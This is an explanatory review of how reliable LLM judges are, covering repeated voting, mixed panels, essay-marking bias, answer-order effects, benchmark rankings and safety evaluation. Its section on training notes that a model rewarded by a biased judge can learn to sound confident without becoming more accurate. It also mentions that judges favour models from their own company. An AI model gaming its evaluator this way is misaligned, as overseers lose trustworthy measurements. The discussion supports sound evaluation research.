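### Voting with one judge

Voting corrects mistakes only if the judge makes different ones on different runs. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran each judge several times at a temperature of 0.7 on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges, and took the majority verdict. They also measured the correlation between the errors of different runs, where 0 means that the runs err independently and 1 means that they all get the same pairs wrong. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models.

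Voting therefore helped little. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of pairs with one run and 48.2% with five, a gain of eight pairs. Even that gain is odd, because the model was usually wrong, and five votes with independent errors would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. Across the panels on LLMBar, predictions from the formula for independent votes differed from the real accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points. Accounting for the correlation between votes reduced the median error to 0.8 points.

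A high correlation partly means that the judge is steady, so a vote has little to correct. Noisier judges gain more from voting, as Haldar and Hockenmaier found with votes over three runs.

### Panels of different judges

Models from different companies might make different mistakes. A standard formula converts a panel of n judges, whose errors have an average correlation of r, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

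effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 answer pairs from RewardBench. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Five small open-weight models, each used with two prompts, made up a weaker panel of ten judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

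The effective number doesn't predict how accurate the majority will be. On RewardBench, the majority of the three leading judges was right 93.3% of the time, slightly above their average of 92%. On a set of safety comparisons, the majority was right 68% of the time, below the average of 71%. Adding weaker judges to a panel of leading ones made the errors more independent, but on RewardBench the mixed panel's majority was right less often than the majority of the three leading judges.

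Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, treating every vote as a separate observation produced a statistically significant winner, but counting each answer pair once did not.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar problem with nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority label from 100 people. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected if the judges' votes were independent.

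The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this task and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. That comparison favours the single judge, because Kohli identified the best one with the same human labels used to score it. An evaluator without labels wouldn't know which of the nine judges to trust. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, since the human annotators disagreed on many of the sentences.

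Neither study added a misleading closing remark. But if every judge in a panel reads the same remark, there is little reason to expect their reactions to cancel out.

### An audit of twelve essay judges

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay-marking study that measured halo, shows how much repetition can reduce variation in marks. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. Twelve judges each marked 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The table divides the variation in marks by source.

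| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays | 56.7% |
| Differences between essay topics | 3.5% |
| Some judges being harsher overall | 16.7% |
| Some judges being harsher on particular topics | 1.0% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Repeated marking by the same judge | 7.8% |

Differences between one judge's repeated markings of the same essay account for about a fifth of the variation that doesn't come from the essays or their topics. Averaging unlimited runs of that judge would still leave the other four-fifths.

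Averaging over all twelve judges wouldn't remove their shared harshness. Eleven of the twelve marked below the human scores on average, and the panel's average was 88 points below them. Individual judges ranged from Llama 3.3 70B, at 30 points above the human scores, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 189 points below. The human scores came from essay-correction websites, which are an imperfect standard, but *LLM Judges as Raters* found that all the judges it tested on a set of English essays were also harsher than two trained raters.

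Correlation with human scores, a common way to choose a judge, can't be used to detect this problem, because subtracting 189 points from every essay's score leaves the correlation unchanged. All twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56.

Updating a judge can change the marks as much as replacing it. Marks for the same essays fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and rose by 125 between two versions of Amazon's Nova Lite. The other three updates changed them by 19 to 71 points. The hosting service may have caused part of these changes, since the study couldn't separate the effects of the models from those of the software running them.

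With a pass mark of 600, a harsh judge wrongly fails essays that passed on their human score. Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap judges, did this to 56% of all essays. Sunkavalli then measured its average error on 100 human-scored essays and adjusted its marks on the other essays by that amount. Wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result. The correction wasn't part of the original plan, but Sunkavalli did test it on essays that hadn't been used to set it.

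This kind of calibration removes a constant error, but not the effect of a warm closing remark that appears in only some reports. An evaluator also has to repeat the calibration when the model changes. To check for a change, the evaluator can mark the same essays with both versions. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, though the smallest needed about 100.

### Reliability figures that describe the reports

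Some familiar statistics are misleading when evaluators use them to check whether a remedy worked. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines three from research on exams. One, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. Its maximum is 1, and a value near 0.5 looks poor.

Zhu constructed short science answers so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 misjudged 4.7% of the items. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked just as unreliable on this measure.

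The low KR-20 comes mainly from the answers. Each answer contained a random selection of correct points, so whether it satisfied one item revealed little about whether it satisfied the others. The average correlation between items was 0.098, and a standard version of the formula gives 10 × 0.098 / (1 + 9 × 0.098), or 0.52, without using any information about the judge. In simulations that held the judge's error rate constant, changing only the spread of quality among the answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

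The other two statistics look like the accuracy of a pass-or-fail decision but measure something else. For a judge that never makes a mistake, one was 0.54 to 0.68 and the other 0.75 to 0.85. Comparing verdicts directly with known answers was more useful, because it showed that Haiku passes too much, which an evaluator can act on. Haiku accepted 10.4% of missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

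A judge can also give stable verdicts because it ignores the work it is judging. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested seven judges with edits that preserved the meaning of a text and small edits that changed it. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when the meaning stayed the same, but only 0.319 for changing it when the meaning changed. Any test of a remedy therefore also needs some reports with a planted fault, as does the test of successive models proposed earlier.

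### Swapping two answers

Rerunning a prompt repeats any order effect, but swapping the answers lets the evaluator detect the effect and average it out. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026), four small judges compared 100 pairs of answers from JudgeBench with sampling turned off. Rerunning the prompt changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47, depending on the judge.

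*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends the usual rule, which is to record a tie when the two orders give different verdicts. On the full set of 534 JudgeBench pairs, the first verdict was right 60% to 69% of the time when the two verdicts agreed and 47% to 51% when they disagreed. When they disagree, one must be right and the other wrong, so a figure near 50% means that neither order deserves more trust. But even when the verdicts agreed, the judges were wrong on at least 31% of those pairs. Recording a tie is never correct here, because one answer in each pair is objectively better.

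The tie rule can also discard most verdicts. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the verdicts from the two orders conflicted on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

If the judge also says how much better one answer is, the evaluator can keep more information. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores each verdict from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better), with 0 for a tie. If v₁ is the score with answer A first and v₂ the score with B first, then:

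preference for A = (v₁ − v₂) / 2

preference for the first position = (v₁ + v₂) / 2

Suppose the judge calls A much better when A comes first, and B slightly better when B comes first. The scores in favor of the first answer are +2 and +1, which gives a preference of 0.5 for A and 1.5 for the first position. The tie rule would record a tie, but this method gives A a small lead. The method assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. With one run per order, noise could also account for the whole lead.

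How much a disagreement matters also depends on how far apart the answers are. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six judges compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality, showing each pair in both orders. On the readability texts, GPT-5.4 mini kept its choice when the order was reversed on 96% of the pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart, but only 66% of the closest. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well the judge reproduced the human ranking. For close pairs, the correlation was 0.25 and statistically unclear.

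They conclude that disagreement on a close pair is a reasonable tie, while disagreement on a clearly unequal pair suggests a fault in the judge. An evaluator needs some human ratings to tell these cases apart. The argument also applies to rankings, where putting two similar essays in the wrong order does little harm. But when a single report has to pass or fail, the close cases matter most.

### Shuffling a longer list

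Five findings can be arranged in 120 orders, and trying them all takes a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues reordered the score descriptions in rubrics and found that a few orders gave most of the benefit of ten. Among judges that benefited, using three orders improved agreement with people by about two-thirds as much as using ten, and using five improved it by about 85% as much. Randomly chosen orders worked about as well as a carefully balanced set.

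Compared with repeating the usual order, the balanced set clearly improved agreement in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly for judges with a strong position bias. Removing an order effect therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate score.

For the report with five findings, the simplest plan is to move the first finding to the end after each run. After five runs, every finding has appeared once in every position. But most findings still follow the same neighbour, so a fault that comes after a very positive finding may keep looking worse by contrast. Putting the findings in a random order for each run avoids this.

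### Warnings and evidence ledgers

Telling the judge to ignore a misleading feature takes less computation than repeating the judgment or using a panel, but the results so far are inconsistent. A warning about prior scores didn't reduce the drop they caused. A warning about earlier reviews prevented many wrong changes, but also some useful corrections. Deleting a prior score is safer than warning the judge about it. Findings have to appear in some order, so an evaluator can't delete that feature and might try to organise them better instead.

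*What Counts as Evidence?* tested this with 500 invented scenarios in which sources disagreed. One version of the prompt repeated the relevant facts in prose, and another repeated them in a ledger, a structured record arranged by source. A third included the ledger and a rule for weighing the evidence. A fourth, sham version added irrelevant structured text of similar length.

The table shows results for two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. The order effect is how many percentage points the models' choices shifted when the researchers reordered the text. The track-record effect is the same measure for when they swapped which source had been right more often.

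| Prompt | Order effect (Qwen3.5 / Qwen3.6) | Track-record effect (Qwen3.5 / Qwen3.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.8 / 26.7 | 1.0 / 4.6 |
| Sham text added | 16.0 / 11.7 | 0.2 / 0.8 |
| Facts repeated in prose | 6.6 / 3.3 | 25.6 / 13.6 |
| Facts in a ledger | 2.1 / 2.2 | 25.2 / 17.8 |
| Ledger and weighing rule | 1.7 / 1.4 | 64.4 / 65.0 |

The order effect nearly disappeared with the ledger, but sham text alone produced more than 60% of that reduction in both models. Repeating the facts produced most of the rest, and arranging them in a ledger added little. Comparing only the original and the ledger would therefore have overstated the ledger's effect. Tests of warnings also need a sham-text control, because a warning adds text to the prompt too.

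The weighing rule barely changed the order effect, but it made the models give track records much more weight. This supports giving a judge an explicit rule, though it doesn't show that the choices became more accurate, since these scenarios had no right answer. In a smaller Qwen model, however, all four additions made the order effect larger than with the original prompt, and the rule hardly changed how the model used track records.

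### Evidence before preference

Another approach is to make the judge collect its evidence before it states a preference. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), the judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries, with supporting quotations. It then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only these notes, which it can't change, and the total determines which summary it prefers.

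Tapwal and colleagues compared this with asking for a verdict directly, and with telling the judge to consider the four criteria before deciding. Most tests used two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither should win. The researchers gave each summary a false author label, then corrected the labels. Judges asked directly changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, and judges told to consider the criteria first changed theirs 76% to 82% of the time. With fixed notes, judges changed their verdicts 5% to 22% of the time.

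In another test, the researchers made one summary sound more confident. This moved 4% to 11% of direct verdicts towards that summary, compared with at most 2% when the notes were fixed. The shift was largest, at 8% to 14%, when the judges considered the criteria without fixed notes. The confident tone may have raised the fluency score and influenced the other scores.

The main weakness of these tests is that a tie was usually the right answer, so a method that encouraged ties on every pair would also look resistant to labels and tone. Judges with fixed notes declared a tie on 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs when they saw no labels, while direct judges almost never did. The study used five small models and reported no margins of error. The labels were still in the prompt when the judge wrote its notes, so they could have influenced which evidence it collected. Giving the notes to a second judge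 that never sees the original labels would be a stronger safeguard.

### A procedure for the report with five findings

An evaluator can combine these remedies so that each acts on a different cause. None of the studies above tested the whole combination, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | What it should remove | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start a fresh conversation for each report | Influence of other reports and verdicts | Tested on other grading tasks by Temkit and by Xie and Alanwar |
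| Delete earlier scores and verdicts | Anchoring | Tested by Kapetanovic and colleagues |
| Extract the findings, with quotations, and leave out closing remarks | Influence of tone | Inferred, with partial support from Tapwal and colleagues |
| Grade the severity of each finding in a separate call | Influence of one grade on another | Separate calls tested in *LLM Judges as Raters*; severity grades inferred |
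| Shuffle the findings whenever a judge sees several together | Order effects | Tested on rubrics by Xu and colleagues; inferred for findings |
| Have a program apply a written rule | A rule that changes between runs | Inferred, with partial support from Malaquias Junior and colleagues |
| Repeat the grading several times | Random variation | Tested by Yagubyan and by Haldar and Hockenmaier |
| Send close cases to a person | Arbitrary verdicts near the cutoff | Inferred |

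Extraction needs the most care, because a fault left off the list can't affect the verdict. The judge that extracts the findings still reads the whole report, including its closing remark. The evaluator should therefore ask it specifically about omissions, and run it on some reports with the closing remark removed to see whether the list changes.

Judges are fairly good at checking one concrete requirement at a time. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, the best judge of research reports had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on met and unmet criteria) of 94.7%, about the same as people. The best judge of coding agents' work reached 89.4%. But the paper's benchmark excluded criteria that depend on taste, and severity partly depends on taste, so each severity grade needs a written definition. For example, "serious" could mean that a reader who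 relied on this would make a wrong decision.

A short grading scale is probably enough. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that models agreed most with people on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10, though the best scale varied between tasks.

Suppose the written rule is that a report fails if it has a serious fault or if its findings average below 4. The verdict on the example report then depends on whether its worst finding counts as serious. The evaluator has the judge grade that finding five times and sends the report to a person unless at least four grades agree. If the judge calls the finding serious on 90% of runs, the report fails automatically about 92% of the time and otherwise almost always goes to a person. If the judge finds and grades the fault in the same call, the five runs should use different orders.

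If the rule uses only the average, the evaluator needs a margin around the cutoff. With a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, the average of five runs has a standard error of 0.3 / √5, or about 0.13. A margin of two standard errors covers scores from about 3.73 to 4.27, so a report that averages 3.8 goes to a person.

More runs would shrink that margin, to 0.06 points on either side after 100, but they wouldn't correct a judge that is consistently too harsh. So the evaluator should also have people grade a sample of past reports, then use their grades to correct the judge's average error and widen the margin until verdicts outside it match the human ones often enough. The person who decides a close case should see the report and its findings but not the judge's verdict, because people also anchor on verdicts they have seen.

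## Whether unstable verdicts change the results people rely on

Many people who use a judge to compare models accept that some verdicts are unstable, but expect errors on single items to average out over a benchmark. Yorke's rerun of Arena-Hard supports this expectation, because many outcomes changed but the total score barely moved. Critics reply that systematic errors don't average out, and that many decisions depend on a single verdict.

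### When errors average out

Suppose model A answers 60% of questions well and model B 55%, and a judge gets 20% of its pass-or-fail verdicts wrong at random. A's expected pass rate is 56% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) and B's is 53%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, but A still ranks first, and a test with enough questions will show that. Now suppose B writes so fluently that the judge passes 40% of its bad answers instead of 20%. B's expected pass rate rises to 62%, which puts it above A, and adding questions makes this wrong ranking look more certain.

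The errors can therefore be common if they affect every model in the same way. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that this is enough to recover the right ranking when scores have two levels, but not when they have three or more. For example, a judge might score middling answers almost as highly as good ones. A model that gives only middling answers could then beat one whose answers are mostly good and occasionally bad, even though the judge treats both models alike.

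Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much unequal errors can distort a ranking. If a judge's verdicts on a model are right for a share r of answers, the model's score can be too high or too low by up to 1 − r. Two models are therefore certain to be ranked correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). GPT-4's agreement on MT-Bench is 85%, which makes the required gap 30 percentage points. This is the worst case, in which every error raises one model's score or lowers the other's.

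Real judges can still distort rankings badly. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of the questions on a multiple-choice exam correctly. When its answers served as the answer key, the ranking of ten leading models changed substantially. A judge used this way marks a better model wrong whenever that model is right and the judge isn't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges also overrate weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, because the judge makes some of the same mistakes and marks them as correct.

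Evaluators can correct a judge's average with a sample of human labels. But Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Tests against human rankings give mixed results. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 judges' rankings of 63 systems with a ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. The best judge ordered more than 90% of system pairs the same way as the voters, and even the small Llama 3.1 8B reached about 89%. Each figure is that model's best result across several scoring methods, and many of the pairs were probably easy to order.

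*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports a harder test with nine systems and five newer judges. The judges compared the pairs of answers from 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes, seeing each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Kappa with individual votes | Pairs of systems in the voters' order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 34 |
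| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 21 |

The first two judges' results are good evidence for averaging, because these judges often disagreed with individual voters but ranked the systems almost as the voters did. Luna did little better than chance, which would match the voters on 18 pairs. On 16 of the 23 pairs with a clear human preference, Luna didn't reliably favour the voters' choice at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to do so on 22 of those pairs.

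Luna's errors were partly systematic, since it favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the voters did. It also ran with reasoning switched off, which may have contributed. The votes measure what people prefer, so the larger Claude models may have disagreed with them for good reasons.

### The German public-sector benchmark

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for both sides. The benchmark ranks 39 models on summarising documents, answering questions and identifying topics, to help German public authorities choose one. GPT-4o mini judges part of the models' work.

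Over ten runs on 200 items per task at temperature 0, the 95% intervals for the judge's average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The best and worst models were 0.21 to 0.34 apart, depending on the task, so this noise can't make one of the worst models look like one of the best. But with 39 models in that range, the average gap between models next to each other in the ranking is 0.006 to 0.009, and rerunning the judge could change their order. The comparison is rough because the task scores also include measures that don't use a judge. Testing more items would reduce the noise.

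The choice of test questions adds uncertainty too. When Dalerci and colleagues included it, they could separate only 7 of the 38 pairs of neighbouring models on summarising, 2 on answering questions and 1 on identifying topics. Sixteen models were statistically tied for first place on answering questions. Their test was strict, because they counted a pair as separate only if the two models' intervals didn't overlap. Comparing two models' scores question by question would probably separate more pairs, but their advice to read the ranks as broad tiers is still sensible.

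When three judges from different companies scored the same answers, scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of one judge. The judges also ranked the answers differently, so differences in strictness don't fully explain the variation. The test doesn't show how much the ranking of the 39 models would change with another judge, because it compared individual answers, and some of the differences could average out across all of a model's answers.

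### Circular preferences and the choice of baseline

Comparing every pair of models is expensive, so benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare each model with one fixed baseline and rank them by how often they win. The ranking can depend on the choice of baseline if the judge's preferences are circular, or non-transitive. For example, if the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each baseline produces a different winner.

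| Baseline | Ranking |
|---|---|
| A | C, A, B |
| B | A, B, C |
| C | B, C, A |

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (ICML 2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare 20 models on AlpacaEval, using each model in turn as the baseline, which produced 20 rankings. Only 4 of the 20 models kept the same rank in all of them. On average, two rankings put 61% of the models in the same place.

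Those figures make the problem look worse than it is. When two neighbouring models swap places, both ranks change, and chance alone would cause some swaps between closely matched models. When each pair was judged in both orders, the overall win rates never showed one model beating a second, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first. The inconsistencies were smaller. For example, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied with each other, but GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time.

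On single instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were non-transitive in about 4% of cases when the three models were far apart in quality and 8% when they were close. The rate was 21% to 23% for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Position bias caused some of the non-transitivity, but some remained even when the order of the answers didn't affect GPT-4 Turbo's choices. This may be because the judge uses different criteria for different pairs, such as accuracy for one and clarity for another.

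Many items can also contain a circle even when the average rate is low. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar measured average rates of 0.8% to 4.1% on summaries, but 33% to 67% of the documents had at least one circle. Ten summaries of one document make 120 possible trios, so even a 1% rate would produce about one circle per document.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues recommend comparing every pair of models and calculating one overall score for each. This brought the ranking slightly closer to Chatbot Arena's, with about 4 more of the 190 pairs in the same order.

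A baseline that is too strong or too weak can also affect the ranking. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 baselines on the 750 prompts of a newer Arena-Hard. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, beat every other model on about 500 prompts, so using it as the baseline on those prompts revealed little about how the others compared. With o3 as the baseline, 91% of model pairs were in the same order as when the same judge compared all the models with each other. With Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, 98% were. However, a better baseline mainly recovers the judge's own ranking, and on average across the 22 baselines, only about 74% of pairs matched the human order.

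Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many prompts it takes to tell two close models apart. If one model does better on 55% of the prompts where their results against the baseline differ, an evaluator needs 617 such prompts. Getting that many takes about 1,000 prompts in total with the most informative baseline and 1,372 with o3 as the baseline, both more than the benchmark contains.

### Judges in safety evaluation

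Safety evaluators send a model harmful requests, count how often it complies, and consider it robust if it rarely does. Judges usually decide which replies are harmful, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether they stay accurate under three changes. Attacks on a model's safeguards can produce unusual replies (attack shift), different models write in different styles (model shift), and some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise (data shift).

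Researchers compared the verdicts of four specialised safety judges with human labels on 6,642 replies from four open-weight models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. One judge was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. An attack's effect on accuracy also depended on which model it targeted.

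Moving the cutoff wouldn't have helped much. When one judge scored Llama's replies, a harmful reply got a higher score than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

These figures understate the judges' accuracy in a complete evaluation. People labelled only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful, which excludes most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. A judge that flagged every reply in the balanced sample would score 50%. The four judges date from 2024, so current models may do better.

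The evidence about measured robustness is stronger, because measured robustness depends directly on the flagged replies. Of the replies that people labelled, they rated only 22% as harmful. The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest rate after this correction.

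False alarms can make a model look much less robust than it is, because evaluations often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of many replies. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a set of 100 harmless replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one false alarm.

The correction is rough, however. It is too severe when a judge flags several replies to one request, since only one of them needs to be harmful for the attack to succeed. It also leaves out harmful replies that the first judge missed, which would make a model look more robust than it is. Agreement between judges doesn't guarantee that their verdicts are correct, because on some requests the judges were almost unanimous but usually wrong.

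### The RAND report on specialised answers

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can grade specialised work as experts do. Their report from the research organisation RAND, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compares five grading methods and five models on four sets of expert-graded work: 235 school essays, 596 replies to harmful requests, 48 answers about biology techniques, and records of AI agents carrying out a biology task.

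The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' grades, as a percentage of the scale. The non-experts were three people for each set.

| Work graded | Whole rubric in one prompt | Rubric split into parts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 13.6% | 15.9% |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8% | 23.5% | not tested |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 14.4% | 18.7% |
| Biology agents | 3.8% | 8.6% | not tested |

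Giving the judge the whole rubric in one prompt worked best overall. This result is a reason to be careful about how a rubric is split, but it isn't strong evidence against judging criteria separately. For the first two sets, a model rewrote the rubric as weighted criteria and software tuned the weights on artificial examples, so the new criteria may not have matched what the experts valued. For the biology sets, the judge checked the required items one at a time. The difference on biology answers could be due to chance, and checking items separately reduced the error of the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku from 26% to 16%.

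On essays, GPT-4.1 was clearly closer to the experts than the non-experts were, but on biology answers its advantage could be due to chance, according to the report's most cautious analysis. Dev and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the non-experts.

These results support using a judge to estimate average quality, but they don't show that its individual grades are stable. The researchers ran each method once at temperature 0 because they expected little variation, so their margins of error reflect the choice of answers, not the judge's noise. An average error of 12% could come from small errors on every answer or from large errors on a few. All the biology answers came from one older model, so that part of the test doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 would rank different models correctly.

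### What an error costs in each use

Someone ranking many models can tolerate a lot of noise, since a good judge's random errors average out and swapping two adjacent models in the ranking usually does little harm. The main risk is a judge that favours some models over others. A sample of human labels for each model can reveal this bias, which would stay hidden however many more verdicts the same judge gave.

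Training is more vulnerable to bias. Gera and colleagues point out that common training methods rely on verdicts about individual answers. Random errors make the reward less informative, but their effects partly cancel over thousands of examples, while a consistent preference in the judge pushes the model in the same direction every time. If the judge rewards confident wording, the model can learn to sound confident without becoming more accurate.

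Errors don't average out in this way when the decision is about a single paper. If 50 papers lose their place at a conference because of the judge's errors and 50 others gain one, the acceptance rate stays the same, but 100 papers have the wrong result. Earlier examples include papers that an AI reviewer accepted only when they were written confidently, and essays that a harsh judge wrongly failed. However accurate the judge is on average, an author or student needs a way to appeal to a person.

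Averages are least useful for clearing one system as safe, because a single harmful reply may be enough to block its release. Suppose a system produces three harmful replies in testing. If a judge misses 10% of harmful replies at random, the chance that it misses all three is 0.1%. If it can't recognise the kind of harm they contain, it misses all three every time, and neither rerunning the judge nor testing more replies of the same kind will help. People therefore need to check some of the replies that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has human labels only for flagged replies, so it can't show how often judges miss harm, which is usually the more serious error when deciding whether a system is safe.
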